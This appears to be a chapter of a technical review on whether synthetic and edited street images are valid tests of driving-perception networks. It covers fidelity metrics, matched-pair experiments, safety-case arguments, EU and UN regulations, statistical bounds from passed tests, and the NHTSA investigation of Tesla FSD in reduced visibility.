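Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao (2024), in *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration*, define agreement relative to a description of the scene, such as "a car close ahead, rain". A synthetic image $x_s$ is faithful if at least one real image $x_r$ that fits the description is close enough to it:

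$$D(x_s,x_r)\le\varepsilon$$

The distance $D$ can compare different things. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Fidelity*, added the last row of this table:

| Kind of fidelity | What $D$ compares | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Input value | the pixels | a network whose output changes with tiny differences in the image |
| Latent feature | the activity of the network's inner layers | a change in the few features that determine the output, hidden among many that don't |
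| Output value | the outputs | the same output for a different reason |
| Decisive feature | the parts of the image on which the output depends | errors in the method used to find those parts |

Cheng and colleagues prove that if the real image lies within a distance $\varepsilon_r$ of the synthetic one, and every image within that distance gives nearly the same output, then the network's outputs on the two nearly agree. The guarantee covers a photorealistic image only if it is that close to the real one. Adversarial examples show that this distance can be very small, and a generated street scene usually differs from the real photograph in almost every pixel, so the guarantee rarely applies in practice.

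The definition can also be easy to satisfy, because it requires only one matching real image. If the description is only "a straight road", a steering output near zero will match the network's output on almost any photograph of a straight road. Comparing each synthetic image with one particular photograph of the same scene is a much stricter test.

Cheng and colleagues propose another kind of output fidelity that counts only differences relevant to safety. If a network detects a nearby car in both images but a distant car only in the photograph, the results count as equivalent. If it misses the nearby car in both, the synthetic image still counts as faithful, because the network makes the same dangerous mistake on each. They found that tuning a generator for this kind of fidelity made safety-critical errors on synthetic and real images correlate more strongly, and that the best settings differed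 from those for the other kinds.

### Finding the pixels that would move the output

Comparing the reasons for an output requires some way to find them. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, search for a slightly altered image $x'$ that shifts the network's output by a set amount. Starting from the original image $x$, the search minimises

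$$J(x')=\big(s(x')-s_{\text{target}}\big)^2+w\,\overline{|x'-x|}+\lambda\,TV(x')$$

Here $s$ summarises the output as a single number, such as the steering value. The first term pulls this number towards a target 0.1 away from its original value. The second penalises the average change to the pixels, and the third penalises speckle by adding up the differences between neighbouring pixels. The weights $w$ and $\lambda$ set how much these penalties count.

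Suppose a network outputs a steering value of 0.05 for a photograph, so the target is −0.05. The search adjusts the pixels in 80 small steps. It keeps the version that changes the photograph least while achieving at least 80% of the shift, which here means an output of −0.03 or lower. A map $M(x)$ records how much each pixel changed, averaged over its three colour values. If the largest changes are along a lane marking, the steering is most sensitive to small changes there.

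The procedure produces one map for the real image and another for the synthetic one, and averages each over a grid of 16 by 16 cells, written $\tilde M$. Decisive-feature fidelity (DFF) is the mean squared difference between the two grids:

$$\text{DFF}(x_r,x_s)=\frac{1}{256}\sum_{p=1}^{256}\big(\tilde M(x_r)_p-\tilde M(x_s)_p\big)^2$$

Despite the name, a lower value means better agreement, so "map distance" is a clearer term for it.

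The distance grows when the decisive pixels are in a different place, but also when the search had to change the same pixels more in the synthetic image. For example, in an invented grid of four cells, the real map has 0.04 in the cell with the lane marking and zero elsewhere. If the synthetic map has 0.04 in the sky instead, the distance is $(0.04^2+0.04^2)/4=0.0008$. If it has 0.08 on the lane marking, the distance is 0.0004, even though the location is the same.

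A second measure, concept-decisive feature fidelity (C-DFF), shows which kinds of object account for the difference. A segmentation network labels each cell as road, sky, pole and so on. The importance of concept $k$ is the average value of the map over the cells with that label:

$$c_k(x)=\frac{1}{\max(1,A_k)}\sum_{p\,\in\,\text{cells labelled }k}\tilde M(x)_p$$

$A_k$ is the number of such cells. C-DFF is the mean squared difference between the two lists of importances. If the importance of road falls from 0.03 in the photograph to 0.01 in the synthetic image, while that of sky rises from 0 to 0.02, the output has become less sensitive to the road and more sensitive to the sky.

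The search closely resembles the searches that produce adversarial examples. It finds pixels that could change the output, which are not always the pixels that produced it. Safaei and colleagues therefore treat the maps as an approximation.

### 96 street scenes and ten generators

The real images come from KITTI, a collection of recordings made from a car in Germany. Virtual KITTI 2 recreates some of these drives in a graphics engine, with the virtual camera following the real one frame by frame. Safaei and colleagues selected 96 matched pairs from three drives (54, 22 and 20 pairs).

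They then trained ten image generators to turn Virtual KITTI's label maps into pictures. The baseline generator learned only to reproduce the Virtual KITTI rendering. Of the other nine, three were also rewarded for output agreement with the photograph, three for a small map distance, and three for agreement between concepts. They tested a steering network and two outputs of a model called YOLOP, one marking the drivable area and the other the lane lines.

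Output agreement and map distance compare the generated image with the photograph, but the appearance measures compare it with the Virtual KITTI rendering that the generators were meant to imitate. A high appearance score therefore doesn't mean that the image looks like the real street.

The table gives rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and measure how closely the order of the images by one quantity matches their order by another. If better agreement in appearance or output meant a smaller map distance, the correlations in the first three rows would be strongly negative. The held-out scenes are 60 pairs from two other drives that the generators had not trained on.

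| Rank correlation | Steering | Drivable area | Lane lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output agreement and map distance, main scenes | +0.22 | −0.14 | −0.09 |
| Output agreement and map distance, held-out scenes | −0.07 | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| Appearance and map distance, held-out scenes | +0.05 | −0.41 | −0.01 |
| Map distances from two explanation methods, held-out scenes | +0.13 | +0.87 | +0.11 |

On the main scenes, the steering network even had slightly larger map distances when its outputs agreed better. A learned measure of visual similarity and a comparison of the networks' inner layers did no better, with correlations of at most 0.22 in absolute value. The clearest exception is the drivable area on the held-out scenes, where images that looked more like the rendering tended to have smaller map distances.

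Safaei and colleagues conclude that neither appearance nor output agreement shows whether a network relies on the same evidence. The last row of the table weakens this conclusion. For that row, they recalculated the map distances with another explanation method, which measures how strongly the output responds to an infinitesimal change in each pixel. The two methods hardly agree about which pairs have a large distance for steering and lane lines.

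A measure that noisy can't correlate strongly with anything. If the two methods measured the same quantity with equally large, independent errors, neither could have a correlation with a third quantity above about $\sqrt{0.13}$, or 0.36, for steering and 0.33 for lane lines. Given this noise, we would expect small correlations like those in the first three rows whether or not output agreement and evidence are related.

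The two explanation methods agree well on the drivable area, so the weak correlation with output agreement there is more informative. But for this network, the map distance mainly reflects how much the pixels had to change rather than where they changed. Safaei and colleagues found similar correlations after removing differences in overall size, but they don't report whether the two methods still agree on the drivable area when only location is compared.

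### What the 426 mismatches amount to

Ten generated versions of each of the 96 pairs, across three networks, make 2,880 cases. Safaei and colleagues ranked the cases by apparent fidelity, which combines appearance and output agreement, and by the size of the mismatch between maps or concepts. They found 426 cases (14.8%) with high apparent fidelity and a large mismatch. Of these, 163 were for steering, 116 for the drivable area and 147 for lane lines.

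If the two rankings were unrelated, about 389 cases (13.5%) would meet both conditions by chance, 37 fewer than observed. Safaei and colleagues report this excess as statistically significant (p < 0.001), but the ten versions of each scene are not independent, so the evidence is probably weaker than the p-value indicates.

The 14.8% also doesn't measure how often a network gives the right answer for the wrong reason on synthetic images, because the rule uses ranks and would produce some "large" mismatches even if all the maps were almost identical. "High" apparent fidelity is relative too. The average overlap between the drivable areas in the real and generated images was only 0.45, and the average agreement score for lane lines was 0.12 on a scale up to 1. One example of high apparent fidelity for lane lines scored 0.20. Safaei and colleagues used an overlap of 0.7 as the threshold for agreement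 in their earlier study, and few testers would call outputs far below that the same.

The individual cases are more useful than the total. In one example, the steering agreement was 0.94, but the map's strongest areas had moved. A tester can judge from such a pair whether the network's evidence has changed in a way that matters. Computing the maps takes about a second per image, or about 50 minutes for the full set, so this is a quick way to choose images for closer inspection.

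On the concept measure, poles, terrain, traffic lights and vegetation were generally less decisive in the generated images than in the real ones. Sky, buildings and fences appeared to gain importance, but these gains could be chance. Small objects cover only a few of the 256 cells, so their results are unreliable. Three of the ten generators had been trained to reduce the importance of vegetation and terrain, so part of the fall for those two may come from that training rather than from synthetic images in general.

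### A network that steers by a grey patch

A low correlation doesn't show that the map distance can detect when a network steers for a different reason. Safaei and colleagues therefore trained a network whose reason for steering they knew. They added a small patch to the top left of each training image, set its brightness to encode the steering value, and removed the connection between that value and the road. One copy of the steering network learned to steer from the patch. Another copy was trained on images in which the patch was meaningless, so it had to keep using the road.

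The two copies were then compared on 60 new images in which the patch encoded the original network's own prediction. Both agreed equally well with the original, with an average score of 0.66, but their maps differed. The patch contained 3.5 times as much of the map as its area would predict for the copy that read the patch, and 0.7 times as much for the copy that used the road. The map of the copy that read the patch was also farther from the original's, at a distance of $4.9\times10^{-4}$ compared with $2.3\times10^{-4}$ for the other copy.

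This is the best evidence in the study that the method detects something output agreement misses. It also shows how blurred the maps are. The patch covers 4.9% of the image, so even at 3.5 times its share it accounts for only about 17% of the map. The other 83% lies on parts of the image that have little effect on this copy's output, which barely changed when the researchers varied the road and kept the patch the same.

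The road user relies on the same kind of evidence as the original network, yet the distance between their maps is $2.3\times10^{-4}$. This is almost the same as the baseline generator's average distance for the steering network, $2.4\times10^{-4}$. The comparison is rough, because the first figure comes from two networks on the same image and the second from one network on two images. Still, it suggests that a typical distance in the benchmark does not indicate that the network has switched to different evidence.

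The researchers could not make an equivalent test work for the two YOLOP outputs. In another check, they replaced the steering network's trained weights with random ones, and the resulting maps still had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the originals. Much of the map therefore depends on the image, whatever the network has learned. Comparing two real photographs of the same street, taken a moment apart, would help show how large the map distance is without a generator.

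### Training generators to preserve the evidence

A measure of mismatch could also help improve a generator. In the 2025 experiments, Safaei and colleagues trained a small network to adjust a generator's settings, such as contrast, blur and how strictly it followed its guide image. They used 2,126 pairs, including 425 for testing. The average map distance fell by 0.064 for steering, 0.025 for the drivable area and 0.008 for lane lines. These distances are on a different scale from those in the later study.

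The fall for steering is surprisingly large, because nine in ten of the training pairs had a distance of at most 0.064 to begin with. For their average distance to fall so much, the test pairs must have started much further apart than most of the training pairs.

The improvement did not reappear in 2026, when the researchers retrained the generators themselves. None of the nine guided generators had a significantly smaller mismatch than the baseline. The generator trained to reduce the map distance for steering had a larger average distance than the baseline, $3.4\times10^{-4}$ compared with $2.4\times10^{-4}$. Small gains remain possible, because 96 pairs leave wide margins of error.

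All three generators aimed at the steering network also produced badly degraded pictures. But one of them had the best output agreement of all ten generators on the drivable area, with an overlap of 0.58 compared with 0.38 for the baseline. A picture's resemblance to the training target was therefore a poor guide to output agreement there.

Safaei and colleagues point out that both the type of training and the test protocol had changed, so they can't tell which caused the different result. Training also used a shorter version of the pixel search with a different target, so the generators may have learned to reduce a distance that has little to do with the one measured in the evaluation. Repeating the 2025 adjustment on the 96 pairs would separate these explanations.

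### Do better-looking images predict the network's behaviour?

Two earlier studies made simulated images look more realistic and checked whether this made a network behave more as it does on real images. Lambertenghi and Stocco used two image-translation networks, CycleGAN and pix2pix, saving each at three stages of training. They tested the vehicle detector YOLOv3 on about 1,000 pairs of real and simulated images from KITTI and an earlier version of Virtual KITTI. They also tested the steering of DAVE-2 on 197 hand-matched pairs from a small model car and its simulator.

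Thirteen existing measures of image quality were compared with the networks' errors, and those that score one image at a time gave inconsistent results. Structural similarity, which compares brightness, contrast and texture, worked moderately well for steering with CycleGAN, where errors tended to be smaller on more similar images (correlations of −0.28 to −0.39). For vehicle detection with pix2pix, errors tended to be larger on more similar images (correlations of +0.18 to +0.26). A tester who used this measure to choose a generator for the detector could pick the wrong one.

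Measures that compare whole sets of images correlated better with the networks' behaviour, but each translation network provides only one set per stage. With about six sets per task, a correlation of 0.5 could easily arise by chance.

OC-TSS, which compares only the mask of the most relevant object, correlated most consistently with prediction error. Baresi and colleagues later used it to filter test images. For vehicle detection, its correlations with the error ranged from 0.15 to 0.57, so even the highest explains only about a third of the variation.

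Lambertenghi and Stocco also used Grad-CAM, an explanation method, to check whether the detector responded to the pixels that show vehicles. OC-TSS did not predict this. Its correlations with the attention error were between −0.08 and −0.24, so the detector's attention was slightly worse on images with better-preserved vehicles. This fits the idea that similar outputs can rest on different evidence, but the result depends on Grad-CAM, another explanation method whose errors are unknown.

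Image quality can also affect a whole drive. In *Effects of Sim2Real Image Translation on Lane Keeping Assist System*, Pahk, Shim and colleagues (2022) rebuilt a Korean test track in CARLA and trained a network to make CARLA's images look like those from their real car. The lane-keeping system found the lane lines with a segmentation network trained on real images. CARLA moved the car only after each image had been translated.

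| | CARLA's own images | Translated images | Real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from real images (FID) | 322 | 241 | 87 |
| Lane-line accuracy | 82.9% | 84.9% | 89.7% |
| Starting positions from which the car recovered | 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 | not tested |

Like the KID scores for RBT4DNN, FID is lower when two sets of images are more alike. Translation closed about a third of the gap to the real images in FID and slightly less than a third in accuracy. In this case, lane detection improved as the images became more realistic. For the last row, the researchers placed the car up to 1.5 metres from the middle of its lane and checked whether it returned.

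The car also completed every lap with translated images, but failed twice with the originals. The study reports the success rate for the originals as 71.4% in one place and 80% in another. Those rates match two failures in seven laps and two in ten, and the study describes averages over ten runs. Either way, two failures are too few to rule out chance.

Pahk and colleagues conclude that translation made the driving more realistic, but they measured the car's path against the middle of the lane rather than the real car's path. A simulated car that stays centred would be a poor match for a real car that cuts corners. The Munich experiment with Cam2Sim made the more relevant comparison, because the same network had driven the real street.

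The translation also made the task easier. CARLA's lane lines were faint and partly cracked, and the translation network repaired them because the lines on the real track were clear. This is fine for imitating that track, but in a test of worn lane markings it would remove the wear the tester wanted to examine. With its default settings, the translation method had also bent the lane lines, so the researchers had to choose a setting that kept their shape.

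### What a matched pair can establish

If a network gives different outputs on a photograph and a matching synthetic image, the synthetic image is not an equivalent test for that network. Reaching this conclusion requires a good match between the scenes, but no explanation method. If the network fails on both, the failure is real, but the photograph alone would have shown it. Synthetic images add information only for scenes that have no photograph, and matched pairs help the tester decide how far to trust the synthetic images in those scenes.

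The most useful figure for deciding whether to investigate a failure on a synthetic image is the share of such failures that also occur on the matching photographs. If 40 of 50 did, in a hypothetical test, a developer would have good reason to investigate the next one. The tester should also count failures that occur only on the photographs, because testing on synthetic images alone would miss them. A correlation between image quality and average error doesn't provide either number.

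Matched pairs take a lot of work to make. For *DriveE2E*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) rebuilt 15 intersections in Beijing in CARLA and imported 800 traffic scenes. They corrected the road layout against satellite and street-level images, added the traffic lights by hand and aligned everything in a 3D modelling program. CARLA didn't have every vehicle in the right size, so they adjusted the boxes around the vehicles. But the real recordings come from cameras mounted high above the road, while the simulated camera sits on a car, so although the scenes match, there is no photograph from the car's position to compare with the simulated image.

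### When the real counterpart does not exist

An attribute change usually has no real counterpart. Suppose $x_r$ is a photograph of a red car, $\hat x_g$ an edited version in which the car is green, and $x_g$ the photograph the camera would have taken if the car had been green. For a controller $f$,

$$f(\hat x_g)-f(x_r)=\big[f(x_g)-f(x_r)\big]+\big[f(\hat x_g)-f(x_g)\big]$$

The left side is the change in output that the test measures. The first bracket is the effect of the colour, which the tester wants to know. The second is the error introduced by the editor, which a matched pair would measure. Both brackets contain $x_g$, a photograph that nobody took. Comparing the edited image with the original can't separate the colour's effect from the editor's error, because even a perfect edit should differ from the original.

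Photographs of other green cars don't solve this, since they also show different streets, distances and light. Safaei and colleagues accept that matching a particular photograph makes no sense when a tester has deliberately changed the scene. They suggest using the map distance to check whether the network's evidence stays stable, or within an acceptable range, across a series of controlled changes. Such maps could show, for example, whether SeFaR's controller responds to the new scenery behind the road or to something on the road itself, but not whether a real street with that scenery would have the same effect.

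For some changes, a tester can take the real photograph that an edited image is meant to match. For example, the tester could photograph a red car and a green car of the same model in the same parking space on an overcast day. Editing the red car to green and comparing the result with the photograph of the green car would measure the image editor's error directly. If the error were small for several colours and streets, it would be reasonable to trust the editor with another colour. There would be much less reason to trust it with snow, which alters the whole picture. Snow is also harder to check this way, because a tester who returned to the same street in winter would find different parked cars and bare trees.

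The University of Virginia controller trained on CARLA images, so the natural comparison for a generated image is a CARLA rendering rather than a photograph. Repainting the car in CARLA, as described earlier, would provide that rendering for a green car, but CARLA can't render a landscape it doesn't contain.

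## What such tests can contribute to a safety argument

A company that wants to put a self-driving car on the road has to persuade a regulator that the car is safe enough, and increasingly it has to do so with a safety case. The law firm Sidley describes a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to go on sale (*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

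A safety case consists of a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument that connects the two. The main claim might be that the car doesn't hit the vehicle in front of it anywhere in its operational design domain (ODD). This is too broad to test directly, so the developer divides it into smaller claims. One of these could be that the controller does not accelerate towards a close vehicle, whatever that vehicle's colour. The evidence could be 1,000 edited images on which the controller didn't accelerate. The argument then has to explain why the controller's behaviour on these images is evidence of how it would behave on a road.

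### What the rules require

The European Union's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the conditions for approving fully automated vehicles that operate in a fixed area, drive a fixed route or park themselves. An amendment in March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, added detailed rules for self-parking but left the passages on test coverage and simulation unchanged.

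The regulation requires "sufficient test coverage for all scenarios, test parameters and environmental influences", and manufacturers must show that the car's perception copes with bad conditions. The regulation lists fog, rain, shadows and sunlight among the things that can make a car dangerous even when no part is faulty. Tests with repainted images are meant to find dangers of this kind.

ISO 21448, the international standard on the safety of the intended functionality, covers the same dangers. Developers who follow it must look for triggering conditions, such as glare, that make a working system behave dangerously, and must also consider hazardous scenarios that nobody has thought of yet. ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance for AI in road vehicles, including how to argue that a trained network is safe. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping and, as Baresi and colleagues pointed out, requires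 extensive coverage of the operational design domain (ODD).

Under the EU regulation, the authority can't approve a vehicle on simulation alone. It must also carry out or witness a minimum set of physical tests. A manufacturer that uses simulation has to show that the simulation is credible, and that assessment sets the limits within which the results count. These rules apply to any virtual toolchain, so they would presumably cover an image generator too. The right-hand column of the table below suggests what some of them could mean in practice.

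| The manufacturer must | For an image editor, this could mean |
|---|---|
| store every toolchain version used for certification | keeping a copy of the model, which is hard if a provider hosts and updates it |
| be able to repeat random processes exactly | saving the starting noise, prompt and settings for each image |
| find the settings that affect the result most | varying the amount of noise and checking whether the road changes shape |
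| justify the accepted difference between simulated and real results | comparing the network's outputs on edited images and matching photographs |
| explain its confidence in tools from other organisations | measuring an outside editor's errors on street scenes |

Another requirement, much harder to meet, is that the manufacturer validate the toolchain on enough scenarios for it to behave the same way in others. For generated images, the validation scenarios would include scenes that nobody can photograph or render, so there is nothing to check the images against.

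The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted its rules more recently, on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). As of October 2026 they are not yet binding. A UN official expects them to enter into force in January 2027, as CTV News reported in *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The forum voted on two sets of rules, UN Regulation No 185 and a global technical regulation, because countries belong to different vehicle agreements. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists the text of Regulation No 185.

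GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the proposed technical regulation, which requires a safety case, a safety management system, and monitoring after the car goes on sale. Manufacturers have to combine virtual tests with track and real-road tests. In April 2026, the European Commission proposed an explanation of how authorities should check a manufacturer's claims under the UN Regulation. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the explanation allows virtual tests for this purpose, but they should stay within what the toolchain can do.

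### How nine practitioners judge a simulator

The EU rules require manufacturers to justify the difference they accept between simulation and reality, but set no general figure for it. Song, Gao and colleagues interviewed nine people who develop or test automated driving systems, each from a different company, in six countries, to find out how companies decide such questions (*In the Driver's Seat*, July 2026).

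The interviewees judged a simulator's fidelity by its purpose. A simulator that is good enough for testing how a car plans its path may still be unsuitable for testing what its cameras detect. Two interviewees said that light, shadows and sensor behaviour, which image generators are meant to vary, are costly or difficult to reproduce. Another found it hard to assess how realistic images and laser measurements are, and one warned that AI-generated critical scenarios can be unlike real driving.

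None of the interviewees reported an established method for deciding when scenarios are realistic enough or cover enough of the operational design domain. They decided when to stop testing by combining written requirements, measurements and mileage targets with their own experience. One interviewee used goal structuring notation, a type of diagram that breaks a safety claim down into smaller claims and their evidence, but still found it difficult to define "safe enough" for the claim at the top.

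Seven of the nine were contacts of the researchers or came through earlier collaborations, so the study can't show how common these views are. But it suggests that at least some large companies would struggle to give the justification EU law requires. A manufacturer that relied on generated images would have to develop much of the method itself.

### From an edited image to a car on the road

Suppose a developer edits the colour of the vehicle ahead in 1,000 images, and the controller passes every test. (SeFaR's controller would not, since it accelerated in 39.7% of the tests with a green vehicle.) These passes support the claim about a close vehicle on a real road only if five premises hold.

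The images must be valid. If the editor has shrunk the vehicle so that it appears 20 metres away, the controller passes without being tested on the situation in the claim. In the RBT4DNN study, people examined samples of the failures, because invalid failures make a network look worse than it is. A safety case relies on the passes, so people would have to examine a sample of those as well. If 9% of the images were invalid at random, the developer would lose little, with 910 of 1,000 tests still useful. It would be much worse if the vehicle tended to disappear from the hardest scenes, such as those with a dark car at night, because those are the tests the controller was most likely to fail.

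The oracle must also be correct, and "does not accelerate" is a weak standard for safe driving. A car that holds its speed at 30 km/h passes the test even if it is 10 metres from a stationary vehicle and will hit it in 1.2 seconds. The developer can reasonably limit the claim to acceleration if another part of the safety case covers braking. A stricter oracle could use the time to collision, which the EU regulation defines for simple cases as the distance divided by the relative speed. The developer would need a simulator or a recorded drive to supply the speed.

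"Whatever its colour" also covers colours the developer didn't think of, in every kind of light. A list of green, blue and black leaves out silver cars, which are hard to see in fog. The developer could instead take the colours from vehicle registrations and the conditions from weather records for the area where the car will drive. But twelve colours, six vehicle types, five kinds of light and four kinds of weather give 1,440 combinations, too many for 1,000 images to cover. Fewer than 100 well-chosen images can include every pair of attributes, such as silver with fog or a truck with low sun. These could reveal faults that depend on one or two attributes, but could miss faults that depend on three.

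The safety argument also depends on fidelity, meaning that the controller has to respond to an edited image much as it would to a photograph of the same scene. Similar outputs on matched pairs are only partial evidence of this. Safaei and colleagues present their comparison of the underlying evidence as a diagnostic, "rather than a standalone safety certificate". The best available check is a direct comparison for the edited attribute, such as photographs of the same car model in two colours. A good result would support using that editor to repaint cars, but not to add snow.

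Finally, the result has to hold for the whole vehicle. A failure in the test could be harmless, because a separate emergency brake might stop the car even when the controller accelerates. A pass could also be misleading, because a network can behave differently once engineers have converted and compressed it to run on the car's own computer, as one practitioner interviewed by Song and colleagues noted. To address this, the developer can feed the same images to that computer and then drive the car on a track behind cars in the colours that gave the worst results.

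Generated tests could make the official track tests more useful. The European Commission requires tests of following another vehicle with different vehicle types, speeds, bends and lane positions. It doesn't list colour, but an authority can request additional scenarios from the car's operational design domain. If the network failed on generated images of a green car, the authority would have a reason to request a track test with one.

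### What 1,000 passes show

Even if all five premises hold, 1,000 passes leave some room for failures. Suppose the controller fails on a share $p$ of all the images the generator could produce. The chance that it passes $n$ independent tests in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If a network passes 1,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 0.3%. At any higher failure rate, the chance of 1,000 passes would be less than 5%.

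The tests are rarely independent, however. In SeFaR's design, with ten edits of each of 100 seeds, edits of the same seed may tend to pass or fail together. Statisticians often allow for this with an effective number of tests. With $k$ seeds, $m$ edits of each seed and a correlation $\rho$ between the results for the same seed,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{km}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 tests are worth $1000/5.5$, or about 182 independent ones, and the bound rises to about 1.6%.

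| Correlation between edits of the same seed | Effective number of tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 526 | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 182 | 1.6% |
| 1 | 100 | 3.0% |

The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption that 1,000 passes can't confirm, because data without any failures can't show whether failures cluster by seed. A cautious developer would therefore assume a correlation of 1 and count only the 100 seeds, especially since the formula is only approximate when there are no failures.

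More edits of the same seeds help little. With 100 seeds and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of tests can never exceed 200, so the bound stays near 1.5% even after a million edits. A thousand different seeds with one edit each would lower it to 0.3%, provided the seeds are independent. RBT4DNN can generate many new scenes, so to lower the bound it makes sense to use the computing time on new seeds.

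If the developer follows SeFaR and uses only seeds that the controller handles correctly, the bound doesn't apply to the failure rate across all scenes, which could be much higher.

### Why the bound is not a rate per mile

The bound applies to the mixture of images in the test. On a road, the number of failures also depends on how often each situation occurs:

$$\text{failures per mile}=\sum_s e_s\,p_s$$

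Here $e_s$ is the number of times per mile that the car meets situation $s$, and $p_s$ is the chance that it then responds dangerously. Generated tests can at best estimate $p_s$, and $e_s$ has to come from traffic data.

Suppose the controller fails in 10% of encounters with green vehicles and never with other colours. If half the test images show a green vehicle, it fails 5% of the tests. If one vehicle in 50 on the road is green, it fails in only 0.2% of encounters there, so the test overstates the failure rate. A test with too few of the vehicles that cause failures would understate it.

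It is also unclear what counts as one encounter. At 20 camera images per second, a failure rate of 0.3% per image would mean an error about every 17 seconds behind a close vehicle, if the errors were independent. Isolated errors would probably do no harm. But consecutive images are nearly identical, so errors are likely to occur in runs, and a run of 40 would make the car accelerate for two seconds. The rate per image could be the same in both cases, so estimating a failure rate for the road requires closed-loop tests.

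### Why one failure can outweigh many passes

The claim about a close vehicle is meant to hold "whatever its colour", so one confirmed case in which the controller accelerates towards a close green car makes it false, however many other cars the controller has stopped behind. Passed tests can never prove the claim, because there are always more colours, streets and kinds of light than anyone has tested. Tests can also easily miss rare faults. A fault that affects one image in 1,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing in 1,000 independent tests.

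Refuting a claim also takes fewer premises than supporting it. The tester needs a valid image, a correct oracle and sufficient fidelity. If the claim is about the whole vehicle, the failure must also affect the whole vehicle. But the images don't have to be independent or representative of traffic, and the list of colours doesn't have to be complete. A tester may therefore search for failures as aggressively as possible. The failure rate from a search such as AUTHENTICATION's is a poor estimate of risk, but a car that the network misses and people can plainly see is still a counterexample.

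Before a failure can refute a claim, testers have to rule out other explanations for it. People who don't know the controller's output should agree that the vehicle is close and in the same lane. The acceleration should be clearly above zero, since an output of 0.01 could be noise. The failure should also appear when the tester repaints the car by another method, such as CARLA's paint setting. For a claim about real roads, the most convincing confirmation would be the same failure with a real green car on a test track.

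Many safety claims are about failure rates, and a single failure doesn't refute them. If the developer claims that the controller fails on less than 1% of such images, one failure in 1,000 independent tests still supports the claim, because it puts an upper bound of about 0.5% on the failure rate. The developer would still want to know what caused the failure, because a cause that is rare in the test may be common on a particular road.

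After a confirmed failure, the developer can weaken the claim, exclude the situation from the ODD or retrain the network. Heavy fog can be excluded only if the car can recognise it, and green cars can't be excluded at all, since other people choose what they drive. If the developer retrains the network on the failing images, the next test needs new seeds.

### Crashes in glare and dust

US investigators are currently examining whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) can recognise bad visibility. Despite its name, FSD is a driver assistance system, so the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. FSD relies entirely on cameras, and its degradation detection system is supposed to detect when visibility is too poor for them and warn the driver.

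The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD in October 2024. It closed this stage on 18 March 2026 with a summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), that reports nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, such as glare or airborne dust, or gave no warning until just before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

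Tesla began developing an update to the detection system in June 2024. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed at the time. Tesla also described gaps in its data, which NHTSA believes may have led to under-reporting of crashes.

On the same day in March, NHTSA opened an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of the investigation, which covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles and six more recent incidents that may be related. In July, it sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The letter refers to an "alleged defect", so the agency had not yet established a defect. NHTSA asked how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear weather, fog, smoke and glare, and which conditions it can't recognise. Tesla had until 12 August to answer these questions. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension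 Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight others, including a request for all relevant tests and simulations. *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (Digital Trends, 2026) described the investigation as ongoing after 13 October.

Repainted images could test one part of this problem. A tester could take recordings in which a car is clearly visible ahead, add dust or fog in small steps, and note the level at which the network stops detecting the car and the level at which the system warns the driver. The warning has to come first, early enough for the driver to react. At 100 km/h, a car travels 83 metres in the three seconds a driver might need to take over. If the network stopped detecting the car before any warning appeared, that would be a possible counterexample to the claim that the system recognises its own limits. CARLA can run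 the same test with its numeric settings for fog and dust, and it also provides the exact distance to the car. The generated images would add real streets and more varied dust clouds.

Glare is harder to test by editing photographs. Low sun can overload a camera's sensor, and the camera also adjusts its exposure, so some detail is lost before the photograph can be edited. Painting a bright sun onto a finished photograph reproduces neither effect. In April 2025, Tesla claimed that a "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the problem of glare, and NHTSA has asked for a technical description and test results. If the capability means that the network works from raw sensor data, edited photographs would be the wrong kind of input, and the tester would need to record raw data with the car's own cameras facing a real low sun.
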